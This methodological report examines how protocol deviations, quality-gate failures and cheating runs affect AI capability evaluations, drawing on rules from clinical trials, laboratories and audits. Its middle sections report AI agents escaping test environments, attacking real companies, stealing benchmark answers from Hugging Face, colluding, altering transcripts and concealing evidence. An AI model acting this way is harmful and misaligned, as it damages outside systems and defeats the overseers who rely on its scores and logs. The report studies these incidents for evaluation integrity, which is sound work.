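Specifying the analysis in advance prevents a team from trying several methods and keeping the one that gives the result it wants. If the data make the planned method unsuitable, the team can still change it without knowing which group the change will favour. Hong and colleagues registered a z-test, which compares two proportions but is unreliable when very few people succeed. They replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts, before they knew who was in which group.

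The change did not affect the conclusion for the primary outcome, where a z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.64 instead of 0.759. It matters more for growing cells, where a basic z-test on the full groups gives about 0.04, which would have counted as significant, while Fisher's test gave 0.059. With the continuity correction that some software applies by default, the z-test also gives about 0.06. A protocol that specifies only a "z-test" therefore leaves open a choice that can determine whether a result is significant. The change is credible here because the team was blinded and could not have known that it would weaken one of its findings.

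An analysis planned in advance can also turn out to be unfair. In their case study, Shah and colleagues compared judges with simple software. The judges had a record of replaced rules, and the software looked up the same record. The planned measure subtracted false alarms from correct catches, and it counted any objection to a correct answer as a false alarm. But the software could only object that a rule was no longer in force, while the judges could also object to arithmetic or missing information.

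On the planned measure, the judge Gemma 4 did 45 points worse than the software. In a post-hoc analysis that counted only objections about whether a rule was valid, it did 6 points worse, with an interval from −20 to +8. Shah and colleagues report the planned result first, then use the post-hoc analysis to explain why that result should not be taken as evidence that adding a judge makes a correct record less useful. Because the post-hoc analysis weakens their claim, readers have less reason to suspect that they chose it for its result.

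Sometimes the original analysis contains an error. METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, corrected its method in March 2026, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The correction made the estimates more accurate, but a change of this size can affect a decision. If a model's estimate fell from 10 hours to 8, it would drop below a danger threshold of 9 hours even though the model hadn't changed. The team should recalculate the estimates for all the models it compares, publish the old and new figures, and check whether the threshold was based on estimates with the same error.

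### Moved pass marks

A pass mark fixed in advance stops a developer from deciding what is dangerous after learning what its model can do. The developer that raised the mark from 20 to 25 after its model solved 22 tasks may have had a sound argument for the change, but it looked for one only because the model had failed. If the model had solved 18, the developer probably would not have looked for reasons to lower the mark.

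Hong and colleagues changed several standards, and the timing and the data available differed each time.

| Change in the biology trial | When | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| A looser accuracy standard for moving on from the first task | Day 2, after low early success rates | Who could start later tasks |
| A lower DNA yield for a measure of partial progress | Before anyone submitted a sample | That measure |
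| A pass mark for virus production one fifth of the original | After the study, before unblinding | The primary outcome |

Only the second change is an amendment as defined here. The other two came after relevant data existed, so they are deviations, although Hong and colleagues call all three amendments.

The most important change was to the pass mark for virus production. The researchers explain that participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. The researchers set the new mark to match what their own staff had achieved, so it had a basis outside the participants' results. They did not yet know who had used language models, so they could not choose a mark that favoured one group.

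Blinding protects the comparison between groups but not the success rates. Lowering the pass mark can only let more people pass, so the rates of 5.2 and 6.6 percent could not have been higher under the original mark. The claim that few novices completed the core tasks therefore still holds. The ratio of the two groups' success rates could have moved in either direction, and reporting it under both marks is the simplest way to show whether the change mattered.

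A registration can also leave room for choice by setting two pass marks. In *IatroBench*, six control scenarios tested whether models were suitably cautious. The registration set a target of no more than 1.0 for average omission harm, and a decision rule that the upper end of the interval should be no more than 1.5. The average was 1.15 and the interval ended at 1.37, so the result missed the target but met the rule. Gringras reports both and lists the hypothesis as supported. Neither pass mark changed, but a reader who used the target as the standard would conclude that the hypothesis was not supported.

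### Failed quality gates

Some pass marks, called quality gates, apply to the test itself, so that a team doesn't draw conclusions using a faulty answer key or an unreliable scorer. Shah and colleagues set two in their case study on Indian rooftop-solar rules. People had to agree that at least 95 percent of a sample from the answer key was correct, and the automatic scorer had to agree with a person on at least 95 percent of replies.

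The study failed both gates. People judged 23 of 40 answers correct (57 percent), and the scorer agreed with a person on 35 of 50 replies (70 percent). Shah and colleagues then dropped the gates and decided to report the figures instead. They also loosened the rule for keeping test cases, which left them with 42 cases instead of 6. They made these changes before giving any model a test item.

Given the timing, nobody could have dropped the gates because a particular model did well. But the team had already seen the data that the gates were meant to check, and the gates had failed. The change was therefore an amendment with respect to the model results, but a deviation with respect to the gates.

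The timing doesn't improve the answer key either. Many of the "correct" answers left out a rule that also affected the decision, so a judge that objected to them may have been right. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 37 of 42, and this key can't show how many of those objections were mistakes. The results for catching replaced rules are less affected, because the authors had checked and corrected the links those items relied on.

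The failed scorer check is harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues found that the scorer had followed the written rule in all 15 disagreements, and concluded that people find the rule hard to apply by hand. That may well be true, but they reached this explanation after the check failed. Having a second person score the same replies would have tested it.

They also repeated the main comparisons without the cases whose answers people had found flawed. Every result kept the same direction, but the two that had been statistically significant no longer were (the p-values rose from 0.043 to 0.083). People had checked only a sample of the answers, so other flawed ones probably remained.

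In the final paper, Shah and colleagues treat the case study as descriptive and base their conclusions on the internet standards, whose publisher keeps its own record of replacements. This addresses the problem that the gates had revealed. A team without time to build a new answer key before a release can still limit its claims to those that the faulty key does not affect.

Gringras registered a quality check but did not run it. He was to revise the scoring prompt if doctors' agreement with Claude Opus, which produced the scores for the main results, was below a kappa of 0.60. Two doctors scored 100 answers, but he compared their scores with those of Gemini 3 Flash instead. Claude Opus had scored only seven of those answers. Its average omission harm score for the seven was 1.43, while the doctors' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap suggests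 that the doctors, who used a different scoring guide, were far more lenient than Claude Opus.

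## Failed test environments and models that cheat

Evaluators can follow every step of a protocol and still run a different test from the one they planned. Protocols for cyber evaluations usually assume that the model works in a sealed environment and solves its tasks by permitted means. A fault in the infrastructure can make the first assumption false, and the model's actions can make either one false.

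In the 100-task example, where the protocol forbids internet access, different deviations support different inferences. Someone may have left a connection open, which is the evaluators' mistake and may have had no effect on most runs. The model may have broken out of an environment that was properly isolated, which spoils the planned measurement but demonstrates a hacking skill, possibly a greater one than the tasks require. Or the model may have stayed inside the environment and taken a forbidden shortcut, obtaining the hidden file through a fault in the test software without breaking into the simulated computer. Success on that task is then no evidence of the skill it was meant to measure, even if everything else worked.

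### An environment that was never sealed

Irregular builds and runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. In some of its tests, the machines had unintended internet access, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into outside organisations. Irregular insisted that this was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The developers also blame a misconfiguration.

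The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a breach during one of OpenAI's tests. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, the same kind of task as in the 100-task example. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

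In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

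Anthropic's first automated search overlooked a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. The known incidents involve seven runs in total.

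The count of seven doesn't measure how many scores are invalid, because Anthropic was looking mainly for harm to outsiders. A model that only looked up a published solution would have harmed nobody, but its score would be invalid too. Finding such runs would require searching for any use of the internet that helped with a task, harmful or not.

The fault could also have lowered scores. In two of the July incidents, the model turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. If the target was unreachable, failing the exercise was not evidence that the model lacked skill. A low score from this environment is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the only fault were the extra help from the open connection.

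Anthropic's July account gives no scores for the affected exercises and does not mention withdrawing, keeping or rerunning any of them. Anthropic did audit CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks used in its published assessment of Mythos 5, but it describes the audit as a check for signs of harm. Readers would also need to know how many runs used the open environment and how much those runs contributed to any published figure.

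Irregular has disclosed less. Its post-mortem gave no total number of incidents, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post-mortem attributed the public cases to "a single evaluation scenario". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, although Irregular may have meant only the shared company name. If one scenario was at fault, evaluators can drop it and keep the other scores, but if shared infrastructure was at fault, they have to check everything that ran on it.

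Irregular had published assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, before the fault came to light. No public source appears to establish whether those assessments used the faulty environment. A commentary in SC Media argues that customers should be able to find this out. Whether they can depends on the records an evaluator keeps of each run.

A clear statement that scores are invalid can be very short. In April 2026, Inspect Evals fixed a bug that had made its public version of the *CyberGym* benchmark test the wrong piece of attack code. In its change log, Inspect Evals declares all results from earlier versions invalid.

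Internet access isn't always a fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access in a separate test, in which the model took unauthorised actions online. In that test, only the model's actions departed from the protocol. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports Irregular's argument that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. That is a reasonable argument for designing a test with access, but it can't make a score valid if the test's protocol ruled access out.

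### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can write working attacks on known software vulnerabilities, in an environment with no direct internet access. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, got out of the environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took solutions to the benchmark from Hugging Face's production database.

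METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what the models had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

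The findings undermine the scores in several ways:

- Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible, because the named vulnerability could not be used for an attack. The benchmark's developers had not intended this. On such a task, a failure reveals nothing about skill and a pass would be a sign of cheating.
- Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams, so their results were not independent.
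- Within hours, the agents had a general method for producing the right answer without doing the task. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the answers would have passed.
- Agents had successfully altered small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts examined. Evaluators who use logs to decide which runs to keep therefore need to check the logs as well.

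OpenAI wrote in July that the models wanted secret information to help them cheat. In a later investigation, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The difference matters little for the scores, because neither activity was part of the planned test.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the only customer assets accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, stored in five datasets. If a developer later trained a model on transcripts that contained these solutions, that model's scores on both benchmarks would be suspect.

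OpenAI's July account does not report ExploitGym scores for these runs, or whether the company withdrew, kept or repeated any of them. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour, not their scores. OpenAI could in principle keep the runs of agents that never made contact with the others, probably the great majority. It would first have to show that these agents had not cheated on their own, and Wijk and colleagues warn that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. Repeating all the runs would also be difficult, because OpenAI has deactivated the prototype and removed its researchers' access to it.

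### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A month earlier, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated without leaving the test environment. METR was trying to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

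The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 percent interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the model completes half the time by permitted means? |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long would they be if the discarded runs had gone like the others? |
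| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks on which the model gets a pass half the time by any means? |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This suits a claim about what the model will do by permitted means in this particular set-up, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats gets no credit for a task it could have solved without cheating. It can also overestimate ability if METR missed some of the cheating. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different estimate under clearer instructions.

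Discarding the runs relies on the strong assumption that, had it not cheated, the model would have done about as well in them as in the remaining runs. Suppose there are ten very long tasks, and the model solves one, fails one and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 10 percent if cheating counts as failure, 90 percent if cheating counts as success, and 50 percent, based on only two runs, if the evaluators discard the other eight. METR had a more extreme version of this problem, because discarding the runs left no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

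Counting cheating as success measures how far a model can get when only the recorded result matters, which depends on the tests as much as on the model. METR also considers the 270-hour estimate to be well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates that figure to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, while the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

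METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. The choice of how to treat cheating changes the estimate more than twentyfold, and each treatment has a weakness that more careful arithmetic can't fix. If a developer had set a danger threshold of 24 hours, the first estimate would put the model below it and the other two would put it above. Even the first estimate would not establish that the model was below the threshold, since its interval runs to 40 hours. METR applied its usual rule for cheating but still judged that the result could not support a claim about the model's ability.

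METR instead based its conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. From these it inferred that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, so it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. This argument is indirect, and it relies on scores that came from the developer and that a tendency to cheat could also have distorted. If cheating raised the scores, the model's real ability would be lower, which would make the conclusion safer. If the benchmarks counted cheating as failure, the scores could understate the model's ability, as METR's own lowest estimate could.

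### Choosing a treatment for cheating runs

Each treatment measures something different, so evaluators have to choose the one that fits their claim. Suppose the model in the 100-task example solves 15 tasks properly, cheats on 7 and fails 78. It scores 15 percent if cheating counts as failure, about 16 percent if those runs are discarded, and 22 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the last score reaches the pass mark of 20 percent.

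For the claim that the model is below the threshold, the worst-case bound counts all seven tasks as solved. That gives a score of 22, so the evidence does not support the claim. Undetected cheating is not a problem here, because it can only have raised the score. For the claim that the model has reached the threshold, the seven runs have to count as failures, and undetected cheating becomes a serious concern.

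Discarding the runs is rarely the best option for either claim, because the model's behaviour determines which runs are dropped. Clinical trials face a related problem when patients don't take their assigned treatment, and researchers must decide whether to analyse them by the treatment assigned or the treatment received.

How a model cheats can matter for claims about misuse, since criminals don't care whether it followed a benchmark's rules. A shortcut that depends on a fault in one piece of test software would be little use to them. But a model that breaks through a real security barrier to get an answer has shown a skill they would want, so scoring that run as a plain failure would hide the evidence most relevant to misuse.

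It is usually better to close the loophole, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks. But new instructions may change how well a model performs even when it isn't cheating, so the team should do a bridging run on some of the other tasks.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating before they see the scores. Otherwise, a team may be tempted to call an unusual solution creative if it wants a high score, or a cheat if it wants a low one. In the Irregular exercises, the prompts did not limit where the model could look for the hidden information, so a developer could argue about whether a solution found elsewhere on the network broke the rules. Clearly, though, no one had planned for the model to attack a real company.

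### Void scores as evidence of ability and behaviour

A run that fails to measure the planned skill can still be good evidence of something else. ExploitGym was meant to measure how many vulnerabilities a model can exploit, and the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face cannot be included in that count. But they broke into a real company's systems, and OpenAI concluded that the long attacks models had carried out in AISI's simulations are also possible in the real world.

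The incident does not necessarily mean that the models were more capable than people had thought. The blogger abstatisticalconsulting, in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, argues that the attack required no jump in ability beyond what was already known from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident also shows what hundreds of cooperating agents could do, so it is weaker evidence of what a single agent could do alone.

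The same runs are evidence of how models behave when they can't succeed by permitted means. METR treats GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating this way. It gives no robust figure for the model's ability, but reports from its own observations and incidents OpenAI shared that the model tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour.

METR finds this partly reassuring. Because the bad behaviour was overt and OpenAI detected and reported it, METR thinks that more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would probably have come to light too. This inference depends on the assumption that a model with those tendencies would be equally open about them. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR notes that in the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

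It is easier to establish what a model did than why it did it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had been told they were offline and kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

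Anthropic also edited what the model could see and restarted it from points in the transcript. At one point, clearer signs that the internet was real raised the share of samples in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic now attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness. It cautions that edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions and that it relied on language models to classify the results.

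None of this makes the score valid. The edited reruns support a claim about how Mythos 5 responds to signs of danger, but the exercise was designed to test a different claim.

### Evidence found by accident

Nobody designed the runs behind this kind of evidence to measure the behaviour, so nobody knows how often it occurs. Anthropic's first search found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which models attack real companies, because most of the runs may never have given the model a comparable opportunity. A more relevant rate would count attacks only among runs in which the connection was open and the intended target was hard to reach, but Anthropic does not report how many such runs there were.

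Known incidents are also a biased sample, because dramatic ones are easier to find than quiet ones, and people who start searching after one scandal tend to look for similar cases. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are also a poor basis for estimating a rate, because they shared information and assigned each other work, so their decisions were not independent.

But a single verified occurrence proves that something is possible. If a developer claims that its model never attacks systems outside a test, one confirmed attack refutes the claim, however the evidence came to light. The developer also can't dismiss the attack by showing that a faulty environment made the test invalid, because the model still took the action and other environments will have faults too. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, considers the Hugging Face attack a major warning.

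A single occurrence is weak evidence of how often a behavior happens, even when the number of runs is known. If a model does something once in 1,000 independent runs, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is about 0.003 to 0.6 percent, a range of more than 200-fold. The occurrence rules out a rate of zero, but an estimate this imprecise can't show whether a safeguard has halved the rate or whether one model is safer than another.

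One good outcome can be misleading, as a test of Anthropic's research model shows. In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in that run, and it kept attacking in most of the continuations. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck. The original run still proves that the model can stop, but it was never good evidence that it usually does.

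Evaluators have to build a test for the behaviour to measure how often it occurs. Anthropic built a faulty capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This comparison is much better evidence of improvement than the incidents were. However, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

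The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to do this kind of work. They would need to run all the models involved, recreate similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. Until someone does this for the models in the OpenAI test, the case of the 700 agents shows only that such an attack can happen, not how likely another one is.

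## Rules from clinical trials, laboratories and financial audits

Drug and chemical regulators, testing laboratories and financial auditors have long had written rules about departures from a protocol. Some of these rules concern how a departure affected the data. Others concern who approved the departure, or whether it would change the decision of someone relying on the result. AI evaluators can borrow from all of them, although the rules were written for conditions that AI evaluations often lack.

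### Important deviations in clinical trials

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, defines a protocol deviation as any departure from the design or procedures in the protocol. A deviation is "important" if it might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. The definition dates from July 2012, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory specialists. *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), adopts it unchanged. The FDA website still marked that guidance as a draft in August 2026.

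The FDA's examples of important deviations include giving a participant the wrong dose, revealing too early who received which treatment, and enrolling people who don't meet key criteria. A visit slightly outside its time window is usually unimportant. A missing signature on a staff list is probably not a deviation, because few protocols go into that much detail. The FDA warns that counting such lapses inflates the number of deviations.

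The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, decides which deviations are important. Under EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of the general standard for running trials, sponsors should set criteria for this in each trial. Its main part took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and a second annex follows in January 2027. Under the FDA draft, the protocol should list the important types in advance, though sponsors can update the list as data come in. For the 100-task test, the list might include any change of model version and any run with internet access, but not a run that starts a day late.

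A sponsor that wants its drug approved has a motive to call deviations unimportant. The FDA therefore asks for a record of every deviation alongside the sponsor's classification, so that its reviewers can disagree with the classification. Sponsors should also check whether minor deviations have become numerous enough to matter. The EMA text recommends acceptable ranges, set in advance where relevant. Going outside a range triggers an investigation and an entry in the trial report, but doesn't automatically void the trial. Similarly, an AI evaluation team could allow three crashed runs in 100 and look for a common cause if a fourth crashes.

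Investigators may depart from the protocol without prior approval to protect participants from an immediate hazard. Under the FDA draft, the change is still a deviation if investigators make it before the ethics board approves it. So a justified departure can still damage the data. An evaluator who sees a model attacking a real company should stop the run, regardless of the protocol, and treat the result as incomplete.

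Under the second half of the ICH definition, a deviation that endangers participants is important even if it leaves the data intact. This is also useful for AI evaluations, which may have no human participants but can still harm outsiders. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests let models harm outside companies, and that fault would deserve investigation even if it had not changed any scores.

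### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Patients in trials often stop taking their assigned treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis counts only patients who followed the protocol closely enough.

Suppose a trial compares a useless drug with a placebo, with 100 patients in each group. In each group, 2 of the 20 frail patients recover, and so do 48 of the other 80. All the frail patients taking the drug stop because of its side effects.

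| Analysis | Recovered with the drug | Recovered with the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Per-protocol | 48 of 80 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The per-protocol analysis makes a useless drug look as if it raises the recovery rate by 10 points, because it removes frail patients from only one group. Evaluators can make the same mistake when they compare two scaffolds. If one scaffold tends to crash on long tasks and the team drops the crashed runs, that scaffold is scored on an easier set of tasks. Hong and colleagues used intention-to-treat for the main analysis of their biology trial.

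Intention-to-treat is less protective when the aim is to show that two things are equivalent. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), notes that two groups can look more alike after patients stop their assigned treatments, for reasons unrelated to how similar the treatments are. Suppose an old model solves 10 percent of hacking tasks and a new one solves 20 percent. If a network fault ruins half of each model's runs and the team counts those as failures, the scores drop to 5 and 10 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, which is within an equivalence margin of 6, ignoring chance. A developer who wants to show that its new model is no more dangerous would therefore benefit from running the test badly.

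### Planning for disruptions

E9(R1) asks planners to decide before the trial how to handle intercurrent events, which are events after treatment starts that affect what a measurement means or whether it can be made. For example, a patient might take an extra medicine or die. The planners have to state exactly which effect they want to estimate, called the estimand, and how its definition accounts for each kind of intercurrent event.

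The addendum describes five strategies, and a model's refusals show how they differ. Suppose a model solves 14 of the 100 tasks without refusing. It refuses another 10 at first, but solves 6 of them after the scaffold prompts it again. It fails the remaining 76.

| Strategy | Question it would answer about the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How many tasks does it solve, whether or not it refuses along the way? | 20 |
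| Composite variable | How many does it solve without refusing? | 14 |
| Hypothetical | How many would it solve if it never refused? | Unknown, but at most 24 |
| While on treatment | How much does it achieve before any refusal? | 14, plus any credit for partial progress |
| Principal stratum | What share does it solve of the tasks it would never refuse? | 14 of 90, if it always refuses the same 10 |

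With a pass mark of 20, a developer would hold the model back under the first strategy and release it under the second. The first is better suited to a claim about dangerous ability, because an attacker can also ask again. METR's three treatments of cheating runs roughly match the composite, hypothetical and treatment policy strategies.

The hypothetical strategy requires strong assumptions in medicine, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the extra medicine. Evaluators are better placed because they can rerun the ten tasks with a version of the model trained not to refuse, although that training might also change its abilities.

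E9(R1) separates intercurrent events from missing data. In an AI evaluation, a refusal is an intercurrent event, and evaluators have to state in the plan how they will interpret it, while a lost log is missing data, so they have to make an assumption about what it contained. The addendum suggests testing such assumptions, for example by finding how wrong they would have to be before the conclusion changed. The worst-case bound is a crude version of this check.

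If an unforeseen kind of event occurs during a trial, ICH wants the researchers to explain how their handling of it changes the question the trial answers, and usually to amend the protocol. The researchers must also state in the trial report whether each analysis was planned, added while they were still blinded, or added later. ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can make the trial less credible.

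Experience since 2019 suggests that this kind of planning reduces disputes but does not end them. After the addendum had been in use for more than five years, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked ICH for an official set of questions and answers about it. People still disagree, for example, about whether a mishandled laboratory sample is an intercurrent event or missing data. Some sponsors also reported that regulators had asked for new estimands after the trial and prioritized them over those agreed beforehand.

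### Good Laboratory Practice

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) governs safety tests, other than trials in people, of pesticides, food additives, industrial chemicals and similar products. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the principles in 1981 and revised them in 1997. The revision appears in the OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998). This version still seems to be in force, since the OECD's list of frequently asked questions, which gained a new answer in August 2026, refers laboratories to the principles.

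Under GLP, an amendment is an intended change to the study plan after the study has begun, and a deviation is an unintended departure from it. The definitions used so far depend instead on whether anyone had seen the affected data. The developer in the 100-task example deliberately raised the pass mark after its model solved 22 tasks, which would be an amendment under GLP if the right person signed it. Under the FDA draft, any change made before the ethics board approves it is a deviation. Someone who reads that a study had "two amendments and no deviations" therefore needs to know whose definitions the authors used.

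Under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), one person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. The director approves amendments with a dated signature, assesses and documents how each deviation affected the study, and signs the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. Quality assurance staff who take no part in the study inspect the work and add their own statement to the report.

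In one example from the list of questions, a laboratory mixes a chemical into a liquid without measuring the chemical's concentration, its stability or how evenly it has spread. The study director has to report this as a deviation and assess whether the study is still valid. The OECD makes an exception for crop trials, where workers mix the product in the field and sampling every tank is often impractical. Even then, the study director must make sure the product is fit for the test. The nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation is failing to check which version of a model the provider served.

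The OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981) requires participating countries to accept each other's data if the laboratory followed both good laboratory practice (GLP) and the OECD's guidelines for the test in question. This gives companies a strong incentive to follow the rules, because they can then avoid repeating their tests for each country.

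### The Klimisch categories

Regulators also receive old studies and studies done without GLP, and must decide how far to trust them. In 1997, Klimisch and two colleagues at the chemical company BASF proposed four categories of reliability, which companies use when they register chemicals in the European Union.

| Category | Typical study | Possible equivalent for the 100-task test |
|---|---|---|
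| Reliable without restriction | Follows a recognised test guideline, preferably under GLP | The team follows the protocol and a recognised method |
| Reliable with restrictions | Departs from a guideline or has none, but is well documented and scientifically acceptable | Six tasks have the wrong token limit, and full logs are available |
| Not reliable | Has an unsuitable method or a serious flaw | The scoring code marks correct answers wrong |
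| Not assignable | Gives too little detail to judge, as in a short abstract | The developer publishes only the score |

The second category gives regulators an option between accepting a study outright and discarding it. The fourth separates studies that nobody can assess from those known to be bad. A large share of published AI results might belong in the fourth category, since many of those that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked basic settings.

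Klimisch and his colleagues treated relevance as separate from reliability, so a well-run study can be reliable but have little bearing on the question at hand. Critics object that the reliability categories give more weight to compliance with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) than to scientific quality, and that they leave assessors so much discretion that two people may grade the same study differently.

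### Departing from a laboratory method

Laboratories that test anything from drinking water to steel can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), usually known as ISO/IEC 17025. The third edition dates from November 2017. According to *7.2.1 Selection and Verification of Methods*, an online restatement of the relevant clause, a laboratory may deviate from a method only if the deviation meets four conditions:

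- The laboratory has documented it.
- It has a technical justification.
- Someone has authorised it.
- The customer has accepted it.

Only the second condition concerns the effect on the result. The other three stop staff from making changes that nobody else knows about. Suppose an outside laboratory runs the 100-task test for a developer and wants to halve the token limit to save money. The laboratory would have to show, perhaps with a bridging run, that the lower limit makes no relevant difference, and then get approval from its own management and from the developer.

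A customer who orders a water test usually wants to know whether the water is safe, so its consent to a deviation is a real check. In an AI evaluation, the customer may be the developer of the product under test, which might agree too readily because it benefits from a lower score, while the people at risk have no say. Requiring a regulator to accept the deviation as well would protect the public better.

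ISO/IEC 17025 also covers samples that arrive in poor condition. UKAS (2023), the British accreditation body, requires laboratories to have procedures for such "deviating samples". If the customer wants the test to go ahead anyway, the standard requires the report to include a disclaimer identifying which results may be affected. An evaluator who receives an earlier version of a model than the one agreed could include a similar disclaimer.

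The 2017 edition also made pass marks more exact. NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018) explains that a laboratory reporting whether something meets a requirement must confirm the "decision rule" with the customer before the work starts and include it in the report. This rule sets how to allow for measurement uncertainty. A protocol that gives only a limit of 20 percent doesn't settle whether a model that solves 14 of 100 tasks is below it. The 95 percent interval for the model's success rate runs from about 8 to 22 percent, so the model is below the limit if the rule uses the score, but not if it uses the upper end of the interval.

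### Materiality and qualified opinions

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are right in every important respect. Under international auditing standards, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors set a threshold for materiality when they plan the audit, often starting from 5 percent of profit before tax.

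Small errors can add up to a material one. Three errors that each overstate the profit by $2 million exceed the figure together, though none does alone. The same applies to the 100-task test. Suppose the model solves 14 tasks, two failed tasks had the wrong token limit, two others ran without a tool they needed, and the scorers may have misread another two. None of these faults could change the decision alone, but together they could bring the score to 20. Evaluators who assess each departure only separately would miss this.

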